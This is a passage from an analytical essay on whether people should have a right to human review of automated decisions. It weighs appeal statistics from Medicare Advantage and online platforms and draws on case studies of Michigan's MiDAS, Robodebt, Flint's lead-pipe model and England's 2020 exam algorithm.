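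Huq points out that whether less activity is better depends on the activity. He finds the argument for less activity plausible for lethal drones, if keeping a human involved would limit their use without seriously harming a war effort. The argument is less attractive when a bank stops offering small loans because reviewing refusals would cost more than the loans earn. But people seldom contest decisions in their favour, so most of the money spent on reviews goes to reviewing refusals and penalties. An agency that pays for reviews can save money by making fewer wrongful demands, and has no similar reason to pay fewer benefits.

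Huq does not think these wider benefits justify an individual right. He doubts that scattered individuals can use one to correct an imbalance of power, and points to American criminal procedure, where half a century of individual rights has had limited effect because the state finds other ways to exert pressure. A platform that had to review every suspension might likewise offer suspected drivers fewer trips, which would be harder to notice and contest. He also thinks individuals are too erratic to guard against excessive faith in machines, and prefers frequent audits.

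In his view, a human decision is at best a "useful, although not essential instrument of institutional design". He seems right about the effects on others, because nobody can rely on the people affected by a fault to complain about it. But an auditor who knows that 40 drivers have complained about the same tunnel has a much better idea of where to look. The right to human intervention could therefore make audits more effective, provided the organisation records why people complained and shares those records with the auditor.

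### Who asks for a review

Huq raises a further objection in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. He expects people with more money, education and confidence to appeal more often, whether or not the machine was wrong about them. If human reviewers are also unreliable, they will reverse some correct decisions in favour of the better-off while leaving mistakes about poorer people in place. Both total error and inequality could then rise. In one example, he imagines wealthy parents challenging the estimated exam grades of 2020 and winning higher marks than their children deserved.

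The next table illustrates the argument with invented numbers. In each group, software rejects 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. In the better-off group 40 percent ask for a review, compared with 10 percent in the worse-off group, and wrongly rejected people are no more likely to ask than the rest. The reviewer again corrects half of the mistakes and reverses a tenth of the correct decisions.

| | Better-off | Worse-off |
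| --- | --- | --- |
| People who ask for a review | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong rejections corrected | 20 | 5 |
| Correct rejections reversed | 36 | 9 |
| Wrong rejections that remain | 80 | 95 |

The total error rises from 200 to 220. The better-off group now has fewer wrong rejections and four times as many undeserved acceptances.

The increase in errors depends on people appealing regardless of whether the machine was wrong. Suppose instead that wrongly rejected people are four times as likely to appeal as others in their group, with rates of 80 percent against 20 percent among the better-off and 20 percent against 5 percent among the worse-off. Total errors then fall to about 173, but 60 wrong rejections remain among the better-off and 90 among the worse-off, a wider gap than before. So Huq's prediction about inequality needs weaker assumptions than his prediction about errors, and reviews can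 worsen inequality even when they work well.

Worse-off people still gain a little in both versions, since some of them win their reviews. They lose only relative to others, unless better-off appellants take places or staff time that would have gone to them.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The argument published in Psyche includes no data on who appeals. Medicare Advantage figures allow a partial test, although they cover decisions made with and without software. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, up from 7.5 percent in 2019. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the denials they reconsidered. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded at least in part, while some 3.6 million denials were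 never appealed.

These figures suggest that undeserving people do not file most of the appeals. An insurer that overturns a denial usually has to pay for the treatment, so it has little reason to reverse a correct one, though it may sometimes give in to avoid a longer dispute. The figures fit better with the worry about inequality, because most people do not appeal, even though most who appeal win.

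Insurers report appeals as totals for whole contracts, so the figures can't be used to tell whether the people who appeal are richer or better educated. But a patient's chance of getting an appeal seems to depend on more than the strength of the case. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may be less inclined to fight its decisions. Doctors and hospitals can appeal for their patients, so a poor patient with a persistent doctor may be more likely to get an appeal than a rich patient whose doctor has no time to file one.

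The groups denied most often may also be among the least able to appeal. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined June 2024 requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests for patients who lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. Nursing home residents are often frail, and many would need someone else to appeal for them.

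### Appeals against online platforms

Contesting a platform's decision through its complaint system is free and takes much less effort than appealing a medical denial. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Shavell's model would predict this if a free and easy process encourages people with weaker cases to appeal. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and American health data do not consistently follow the pattern.

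In 2022, people appealed 6.4 percent of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. That was a smaller share than in Medicare Advantage in 2024, yet only 28.7 percent of the appeals succeeded. The figures for different services within traditional Medicare fit the model better. People appealed 1.5 percent of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9 percent of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6 percent of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent.

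A few large companies also strongly influence the platform totals. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog's tally of the platforms' own reports, Maynard puts the reversal rate at 39.1 percent for the second half of 2025 and notes that TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the complaints. A change in how one of them handles complaints could move the overall rate even if the quality of moderation elsewhere stayed the same.

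Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. These users had usually contested the decision once already, so they and their cases are unlikely to be typical.

### Why a high overturn rate can mislead

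Appeal records alone can't establish what share of Medicare Advantage denials are wrong, because people choose which decisions to appeal. In 2024, about 81 percent of appeals succeeded, but successful appeals made up only about 9 percent of all denials. The share of denials that were wrong would be 9 percent if the overturned denials were the only mistakes, and 81 percent if the denials that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the others.

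An appeal can also succeed even though the first decision was reasonable. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later, in which case the insurer made no mistake on the information it had. The Supreme Court faced a similar difficulty in *Eldridge*, where the reversal rate looked high as a share of appeals but low as a share of all decisions.

Comparing three kinds of care after a hospital stay shows how misleading the overturn rate can be. The denial rates come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, and the overturn rates come from the American Hospital Association and the HHS Office of Inspector General.

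| Type of care | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 95% |

Overturn rates are hard to interpret, whether high or low. Judged by these rates alone, insurers handled requests for skilled nursing worst, yet they approved 88 percent of those requests. The low overturn rate for long-term hospitals may mean that insurers were right to deny most of those requests, or that the people who heard the appeals applied the same excessively strict standard as the people who made the first decisions.

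An overturn rate of 95 percent is still alarming. People appealed 18 percent of the denials for skilled nursing, so insurers reversed about 17 percent of all such denials. Missing documents probably don't explain nearly all of those reversals. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care, and raised concerns about the patients who never appealed.

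### Checking the decisions nobody contested

To find out about those patients, someone has to examine decisions that were not appealed. The inspectors' earlier study did this with a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts read every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases. They estimated that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them.

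The sample's error rate of about 13 percent is far below the 80 percent or more of appealed denials that insurers overturned in the same year, but about twice the share of all denials that appeals reversed. For every 1,000 denials in 2019, people appealed 75 and won about 60. If the sample is representative, about 130 of the 1,000 were wrong, so at least 70 wrong denials stood. A sample of this size leaves several percentage points of uncertainty, and one week may not represent a year. Even so, the sample is a much better guide to how often insurers were wrong than the appeal records are.

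The sample also casts some doubt on the explanation that documents were missing. In some cases the insurer had said it lacked the evidence to approve a request, but the reviewers found the existing medical records sufficient. However, this kind of check relies on the file, so if the file is wrong and only the patient knows, a reviewer who never hears from the patient will probably uphold the denial.

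Researchers could use the same method to test Huq's prediction about inequality. They would take a random sample of denials, identify the wrong ones, and compare the incomes and education of the people who appealed and the people who did not. If they sampled approvals too, they would find mistakes in people's favour, which almost nobody appeals.

Random checks are also harder to game. Suppose an insurer could predict which patients would appeal, and approved their requests straight away. It would receive fewer appeals and its overturn rate might fall, but patients who were unlikely to appeal would still be wrongly denied. Reviewing a random sample of uncontested denials would still uncover these wrongful denials.

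## Four systems in which human judgment was removed or restored

A random sample can reveal wrong decisions that nobody contested. Michigan's unemployment agency had used a computer system called MiDAS to make fraud findings, often with no human involved. In 2016 and 2017, rather than take a sample, the agency re-examined every unappealed fraud finding from a period of nearly two years and reversed about 70 percent of them.

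MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt scheme show what can happen when a government takes people out of its decisions. Two other governments returned to human judgment. The city of Flint, also in Michigan, set aside a model that predicted which homes had lead water pipes, and England abandoned an algorithm for school grades in favour of teachers' estimates.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared the wages employers reported with what people said when claiming benefits, and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records did not match. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, if a person did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded that they had deliberately committed fraud. It did the same if they ticked certain answers, even if they also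 said they had not meant to give false information. The software could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the case is named, did not answer a questionnaire the agency had posted to an online account she had mostly stopped checking. The agency billed her $34,475, made up of an alleged overpayment of $7,095 and a penalty of four times that amount. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

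Reported error rates for MiDAS range from 85 to 93 percent because they draw on different reviews. The earliest figure comes from a state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed its own findings in stages. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the first results, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gave the case numbers behind them. The agency published the remaining results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

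| Date | Fraud findings examined | Number | Not upheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2016 | Findings that people appealed to a judge | not reported | 92% |
| December 2016 | MiDAS decided alone (first batch) | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Staff had some involvement (partial count) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | MiDAS decided alone (final count) | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | An investigator was involved (final count) | 22,589 | 44% |

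The 92 percent overturn rate covers only people who appealed, and it includes cases that judges dismissed or sent back to the agency. The 93 percent covers only the first batch of computer-only cases. If those results stood, the agency must have reversed about 74 percent of the remaining 17,800 or so, which brought the final figure down to 85 percent. Huq uses the final figures, which are the best available, although the agency seems to have changed how it sorted cases. It counted about 28,000 with staff involvement in May but only 22,589 by August.

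The error rate was 85 percent without human involvement and 44 percent with it, but human involvement may not explain the whole difference. The agency did not choose at random which cases went to an investigator, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Some of the claimed human involvement is also doubtful. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the system had marked each step "batch", its label for automatic changes, and the steps took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

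When staff made decisions, they could use the same rules as the software, including the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud. They also relied on the same faulty evidence. In 72 percent of the staff-involved cases that the agency had reversed by May 2017, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have done both at once.

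A 44 percent error rate is far too high for accusations of fraud, but it could still reflect some skill. Huq underrates the investigators by calling it "not much better than flipping a coin". If one in ten people with mismatched records had committed fraud, accusing people by coin toss would produce about nine false accusations for every correct one, an error rate of 90 percent.

A reversal also did not always mean the person owed nothing. In most reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. If the problem was averaged wages, the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. So the 85 percent is best read as the share of accusations the state could not support. That is still damning, because the penalties depended on the accusation of fraud.

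CSG, a consulting company, had advised the agency to have MiDAS suggest decisions for an examiner to review. But an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval, and CSG also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. This kind of review might not have stopped many false accusations.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. According to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a later ruling by the same court, the US Department of Labor then told the agency that an automated system may not make such findings. Trained staff took over the decisions and could contact the claimant or employer for more information. The reviews do not cover decisions made after this change, so they cannot show how much accuracy improved.

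The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. It later said that about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused (Michigan Public, 2023). About 3,000 of them shared a separate $20 million settlement, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The settlement covered only people who had paid money or lost a tax refund without a chance to be heard. The court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency switched off the automatic findings.

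### Robodebt

Australia also averaged people's wages, on a much larger scale. Its welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, the government took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year, and compared the result with the earnings people had reported. If the average was higher, the government treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded money back.

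Suppose a student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, or 13 fortnights, then stops work and claims a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200 in a fortnight. (These numbers are invented.) The student correctly reports earning nothing while on the benefit. Averaging spreads the 26,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have earned 1,000 in each. The benefit should then have been

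600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 200 dollars.

By this calculation, the government overpaid the student by 400 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, so it demands 5,200 dollars that the student does not owe.

Averaging works only for people whose earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt, pointed out in The Conversation that it therefore does not work for many people who do not work standard full-time hours. Averaging is especially likely to give wrong results for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

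Before Robodebt, welfare staff who found a mismatch usually sought payslips or other evidence before raising a debt. Robodebt left recipients to disprove the averaged income figure, even though the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year and many no longer had the documents. As in Michigan, people who did not respond could be given a debt by default.

The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, but did not collect all of it. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and reports a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Some of the people may have owed something, so these counts of unlawful debts do not give an error rate comparable with Michigan's.

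In July 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence.

People who contested their debts could reach a human, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that tribunal members rejected income averaging in many individual cases, yet the government kept using it until 2019. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the scheme kept sending the same kind of demand to others.

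In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes. This changed the evidence the government needed before it could demand money. Having an official decide each case on the old evidence would have achieved much less, because anyone who averaged the student's income would also have arrived at 5,200 dollars.

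### Flint's lead pipes

The automated system used in Flint worked well. In 2014 the city switched its water supply to the Flint River without treating the water properly, and the water corroded old pipes and released lead. The city then had to replace the lead pipes that connected homes to the water mains, but it had no reliable record of where they were. Digging up one pipe to check it cost thousands of dollars.

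*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that volunteer researchers built to help. The model estimated the chance of a dangerous pipe at each address from information such as the home's age, value and location, and the researchers updated it as crews reported what they found. Crews were digging mainly where they expected lead, so their results alone would have made lead look too common elsewhere. The researchers therefore asked the city to check other homes, using a cheaper method that exposes a pipe with jets of water. These checks gave them evidence about homes the programme would otherwise have passed over, which is the kind of evidence that bail records lack.

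In 2018 an engineering firm, AECOM, took over the programme and did not use the model. The dig counts below come from Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The 2019 rate comes from the model's builders, as reported in *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say* on the website of their company, BlueConduit. The costs follow from a formula in *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) that uses the $5,000 contractors received for replacing a pipe and the $3,000 they received for a dig that found a safe one.

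| Period | Homes dug | Dangerous pipes found | Hit rate | Cost per pipe replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To the end of 2017, with the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | about 70% | $6,300 |
| 2018, without the model | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% | $22,000 |
| 2019, with the model again | | | about 70% | $6,300 |

The comparison is a little unfair to AECOM, because the earlier team had already dug in many of the places with the most lead. We can correct for this using the city's final tally. According to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026), crews eventually dug at about 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lead pipes and capped another 1,380. At the end of 2017, about 23,100 of those addresses remained, and about 6,750 of them had dangerous pipes. Crews choosing among them at random would have found dangerous pipes 29 percent of the time, or about 25 percent if we leave out the capped pipes.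 AECOM's rate was well below both figures.

It did worse than chance because the city had told it to spread the work across all the council wards, and lead was concentrated in a few. From January to August 2018, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 46. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, they dug at 163 homes and found lead at 156.

The city had political reasons for this. Council members wanted to see work in their own wards, and the mayor, Karen Weaver, recalled residents complaining, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." AECOM's project manager thought people would not trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe. Residents reasonably wanted someone to check their own home instead of inferring the answer from similar ones, since a model can only estimate how likely a home is to have copper pipes, while digging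 shows whether it does. Cen and Raghavan defend much the same demand.

Residents also had some reason to be sceptical of the researchers' numbers. In late 2016 the researchers estimated that the city would need to replace between 20,600 and 37,100 pipes, at least one and a half times the eventual total of about 13,000. They based that estimate on very few digs, mostly at high-risk homes. Their later estimate was much more accurate. After the 2018 digs, they calculated that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had dangerous pipes, and the final tally implies about 5,200.

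Those households had to wait longer. Route Fifty suggests that the city might have removed nearly all the remaining lead during 2018 by using the 2017 method, which is plausible because about 6,750 dangerous pipes were left when the year began and crews dug at more than 10,500 homes. Instead, the groups that had sued the city over its water had to negotiate a return to the model. Under the agreement described in NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the city had to dig first at up to 5,200 addresses where the model predicted lead was most likely.

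CBS News' *Flint's still-unfinished lead pipe replacement* presents the case against putting homes with known lead pipes first. Doing so prevented crews from working through whole neighbourhoods in order, and the city ended up having to check every pipe anyway. If so, the digs at copper pipes in 2018 were not all wasted, because crews would have had to do many of them eventually. The harm came from the order of the digs, since a year's wait meant worry for a household with copper pipes but another year of water running through lead for a household with lead pipes.

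Crews removed the last known active lead pipe on 31 July 2026, according to *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone of completed lead* (2026), an announcement by the state environment department, EGLE. The original target was 2020. Dropping the model explains only part of the delay, since the pandemic, poor records and owners who refused access also slowed the work. In 2024 a federal court held the city in contempt for missing deadlines. The city's water has met the federal standard for lead since July 2016, so residents waiting for new pipes were probably in much less danger than at the height of the crisis.

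### England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020, England replaced an algorithm for grading A-levels with the judgment of teachers, who knew far more about each pupil. The pandemic had led the government to cancel these exams, which decide most school leavers' university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. The estimates were much more generous than past results, so Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust them. The algorithm predicted the spread of grades at each school, mainly from the school's recent results and its current pupils' earlier attainment, then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

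The algorithm kept national results close to those of earlier years, but an outstanding pupil could miss the top grade because nobody at the school had recently earned it. It relied on teachers' estimates for very small classes, which had too few past results to be a good guide. Private schools have more such classes, so their pupils were more likely to keep a generous estimate.

On 13 August pupils learned that the algorithm had lowered nearly 40 percent of the grades their teachers had given them. Protests followed, and Psyche mentions accusations of racial bias and threats of lawsuits. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way, and each pupil received the teacher's grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher. In England, A and A* grades made up about 25 percent of A-level results in 2019, about 28 percent under the algorithm and 38 percent after the change.

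Many more applicants now met the conditions of their university offers, but universities had already given some of the places to others. The government lifted its limit on student numbers so popular courses could expand, but some universities were full and asked students to wait until 2021. Each student who waited took a place that a 2021 applicant might have had. Universities also found it harder to tell the strongest 2021 applicants apart, because teachers set the grades again that year and about 44 percent were A or A*. In 2023 Ofqual brought results back close to the 2019 level, so pupils received lower grades than those a few years older had received for equally good work.

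Nobody can know how many grades the teachers got right, because the pupils never took the exams. The jump in top grades strongly suggests that teachers were too generous overall. A teacher with ten pupils who might each earn an A has little reason to pick out the three who would have had a bad day. But the algorithm could have awarded the right number of top grades and still given many of them to the wrong pupils.

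Researchers could compare both sets of grades with the students' later results at university, but the comparison would be hard to interpret because the grades helped decide which university and course each student entered. A student who got into a harder course because of a generous grade might earn lower marks there than on the course the algorithm's grade would have allowed.

### Why the outcomes differed

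Much of the difference between these cases comes from how accurate the rule was. When 85 percent of a system's fraud findings are wrong, wrong findings outnumber correct ones by almost six to one. By the break-even condition, a reviewer who was five times as likely to reverse a correct finding as a wrong one would still reduce errors. Cancelling every finding unread would also have reduced them. The Flint model was far more reliable, and the officials who set it aside had no better information about where the lead was.

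But the rules in Michigan and Australia were bad whether or not a computer applied them. Michigan's staff often made the same mistake when they followed the same rules. Human reviewers could have obtained missing facts, such as a payslip or an explanation of what the person had meant, but both governments designed systems that could accuse people without those facts. Automation then made it easy to send accusations to tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Teachers in England did have facts that the algorithm lacked, but they also wanted their pupils to do well.

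Whether restoring human judgment harmed anyone else depended mostly on scarcity. When Michigan withdrew a false accusation, public funds covered the cost and no other claimant lost a benefit. In Flint, though, each crew could dig at only one house at a time, and in England some courses were full. Restoring human judgment in those two cases moved other people back in the queue, as a successful review does when the number of places is fixed.

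The speed of the response depended on who could complain. English pupils all received their results on the same morning, knew roughly what their teachers had expected, and got the decision reversed within four days. Many people in Michigan did not learn of the accusation against them until the deadline for an appeal had passed, and the automatic findings continued for almost two years. In Flint, the complaints came from residents who wanted crews in their own streets. Most households with lead pipes did not know they had them, so they could hardly object that crews were digging in the wrong places.

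England and Michigan eventually corrected decisions for everyone affected, including people who would never have appealed. This avoided the inequality Huq expects from individual appeals, though the generosity of England's correction caused some of the disadvantages later applicants faced.

These four cases cannot show how often removing or restoring human judgment does harm. They are well known because something went badly wrong, and an automated system that pays benefits correctly for ten years attracts no inquiry. They also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of human judgment. In Flint, for example, the model ranked pipes rather than people, and the city replaced it with a policy of digging nearly everywhere.

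None of the four systems tested what happens when each person can ask a human to review a machine's decision. Michigan came closest, because people accused of fraud could appeal to a judge. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases settled on appeal and 62,784 in which nobody appealed, so people used this right in only about 7 percent of cases. The agency later reversed nearly 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed.

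## Designs that try to keep the benefit at lower cost

Michigan re-examined its own files and cleared most of the people it had wrongly accused of fraud. Some legal scholars would make that kind of checking the main protection, with no general right to human intervention. Others would keep human intervention but change what the human does, which cases they see, or how early they get involved.

### A right to a good machine

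Huq argues against a right to a human decision and tentatively suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. The machine would have to use sound data and meet its industry's common performance standards. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work. He would not let machines make decisions that involve ethical judgment, or decisions where there is too little past data or no good measure of what the machine should predict.

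The word "calibrated" in the name of Huq's right could mislead a court. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates. If one claimant in ten commits fraud, a model that gives every claimant a 10 percent risk is perfectly calibrated, but it does not distinguish honest claimants from fraudulent ones. Anyone enforcing the right would therefore have to test accuracy as well as calibration.

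In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese reads Huq as proposing a right to whichever decision is better, human or machine. Taken literally, this would let a claimant object to officials who perform worse than software, as well as the reverse. Coglianese expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. Meanwhile, he wants governments to test and validate their systems before using them, and to audit them repeatedly.

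Audits could lower the total error a great deal, because repairing a fault helps everyone it affects. If someone had checked 100 of the fraud findings that Michigan's software made alone, they would have found about 85 unsupported. Audits also serve one of the dignity claims, Cen and Raghavan's demand that organisations take due care before they harm anyone, but they do nothing for people who want a hearing. Coglianese doubts that everyone wants one, and points to eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return to eBay than those who never had a dispute. But people who have disputes probably trade more anyway, and eBay is settling a dispute between two users, whereas a welfare agency is itself the accuser.

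The main objection is that an auditor does not hear from the person wronged, and this affects accuracy too. Suppose software confuses 100 of 100,000 claimants with somebody else. A random sample of 250 files has a 78 percent chance of including none of them. Even if one of their files is sampled, an auditor may see nothing wrong with it without hearing from the claimant. An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints, would be more likely to discover the error. But an ombudsman relies on people to come forward, and Huq wanted to avoid relying on that.

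### Proof before deployment

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. The law would prohibit some uses, and he mentions predictive policing as a candidate. For other uses, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. To be trusted, an algorithm must be tested on the task in question, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code and training data. A trustworthy algorithm can make decisions that need little discretion mostly or entirely by itself. Only humans should decide when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases humans decide, and they use the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

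An agency that plans to have people oversee the algorithm must also show that those people can do so. Developers would begin with quick online experiments on laypeople to see what goes wrong, then test the staff who will do the job. After deployment, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the 41 policies Green surveyed required such testing before deployment.

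The agency would then publish its report and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

This proposal helps meet the demand for reasons and for someone accountable for them. The agency's leaders would have to defend the system in public, and would find it harder to blame a clerk when it failed. But defending the policy would not justify the result in every case.

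Green's proposal would probably have stopped Michigan's system, since any serious test would have exposed its flaws. The proposal is less reliable when the algorithm is good, because Green asks whether the algorithm improves human decisions. The dermatology physicians would easily have passed that test because the AI made them more accurate, but the AI was even more accurate alone. To find the arrangement with the fewest errors, an agency has to test people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together.

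Testing also takes time, and officials keep making their usual mistakes while an agency waits for results. Dane County's bail trial ran for about two and a half years. Public approval carries a different risk, since an elected body may have its own aims. Flint's council members wanted crews digging in their own wards, so the council might well have voted for the plan that left lead pipes in the ground longer.

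### Giving the human a defined job

Even an agency that tests its reviewers has to know what they are meant to achieve. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often add a human to a system without deciding what the human is for. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, explaining decisions, taking the blame, slowing the system down and preserving jobs. They want the law to name the role, or to make the organisation name it, because different roles need different powers. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result. Explaining decisions requires only an understanding of how the machine produced them, and taking the blame requires neither.

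Naming the role would also clarify any loss of accuracy. A law meant to give people reasons can require someone who explains decisions but cannot reverse them, which leaves the total error unchanged. The break-even condition applies if the law is meant to correct decisions. Crootof and colleagues accept that a lawmaker might knowingly give up some accuracy for dignity, a trade they call "debatably worthwhile". They are more critical of having people take the blame for results they could not influence. Such a person looks like the answerable human Tasioulas wants, but protects the people who chose the system.

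Whether reviewers correct an algorithm also depends on the organisation around them. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm's risk score before they prescribe opioids. The company behind the score insists that it does not replace a doctor's judgment, but doctors who overrule it risk prosecution for overprescribing, so they have a strong reason not to use their power to correct it.

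The best evidence for designing systems around the people who operate them comes from safety engineering. Under American rules for systems that stop trains automatically, designers must keep the operator involved, give warnings early enough to act on, and use no more than seven colours on a display. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. A benefits office could likewise record the correction rate it expects of its reviewers and then measure the actual rate.

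The comparison with trains fails for dignity. A railway operator can tell when a train has crashed, but it is much less clear how anyone would check that a reviewer had protected a claimant's dignity. Crootof and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves. Organisations may also be unwilling to admit that a human is there to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter supervision for organisations that describe the human's role honestly and fines for those that describe it falsely.

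### Sending only some cases to a human

An office can also limit the cost by choosing which cases reviewers see. The simplest method uses the model's own uncertainty:

1. The model gives each claim a probability of being valid, and approves those above 50 percent.
2. Staff thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims, to check that the probabilities are right. About 70 percent of the claims rated at 70 percent should be valid.
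3. If they are, the rating also shows how likely the model is to be wrong. When it approves a claim rated at 70 percent, it has a 30 percent chance of error.
4. Reviewers decide the sampled claims too, and the office measures their correction and mistaken-reversal rates at each level of certainty.
5. The office sends reviewers only the kinds of claim in which they remove more errors than they add.

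If reviewers correct half of the model's errors and reverse a tenth of its correct decisions, they should see the claims where the model has more than a one in six chance of being wrong, which are those rated between about 17 and 83 percent.

The fourth step is necessary because people may also struggle to judge a claim that the model is uncertain about. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) tests directly for cases where people have information that the model lacks. The method groups cases that the model cannot tell apart, then checks whether human judgments within a group predict the outcomes, which they could do only if people were using such information.

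Suppose a model rates each of 200 claims as 70 percent likely to be valid, and 140 of them are valid. The model approves all 200. Caseworkers would approve 120 and refuse 80. The next table uses invented numbers to show two ways this could turn out.

| | Caseworkers know something extra | Caseworkers are guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid claims among the 120 they would approve | 108 | 84 |
| Valid claims among the 80 they would refuse | 32 | 56 |
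| Errors if the model decides | 60 | 60 |
| Errors if caseworkers decide | 44 | 92 |

A little extra knowledge on the caseworkers' part is not enough. If 96 of the 120 claims and 44 of the 80 were valid, their judgments would be somewhat informative, but letting them decide would still produce 68 errors.

The Colorado trial supports this approach, but most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did worse than the algorithm even though they had extra information. An office therefore has to measure how well its own staff use the extra information they have.

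The dignity claim this design serves best is the right to be an exception, because people whose predictions are uncertain get the most care. Its main weakness is that the model's output determines who gets a human reviewer, so someone the software has confused with a stranger may get a rating of 2 percent and never reach one. The design may also do little to make people feel fairly treated, since having an expert supervise only the uncertain cases made no detectable difference in the loan experiment by Yurrita, Draws and colleagues.

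### Separating the hearing from the decision

A driver suspended because of a faulty location log needs someone to correct the log, but that person does not have to decide the case. An organisation could split the two jobs. A human would show the driver the facts on file, listen to the driver's account, check any evidence and correct any errors. The organisation would then rerun the model on the corrected record, using the same rules as for everyone else.

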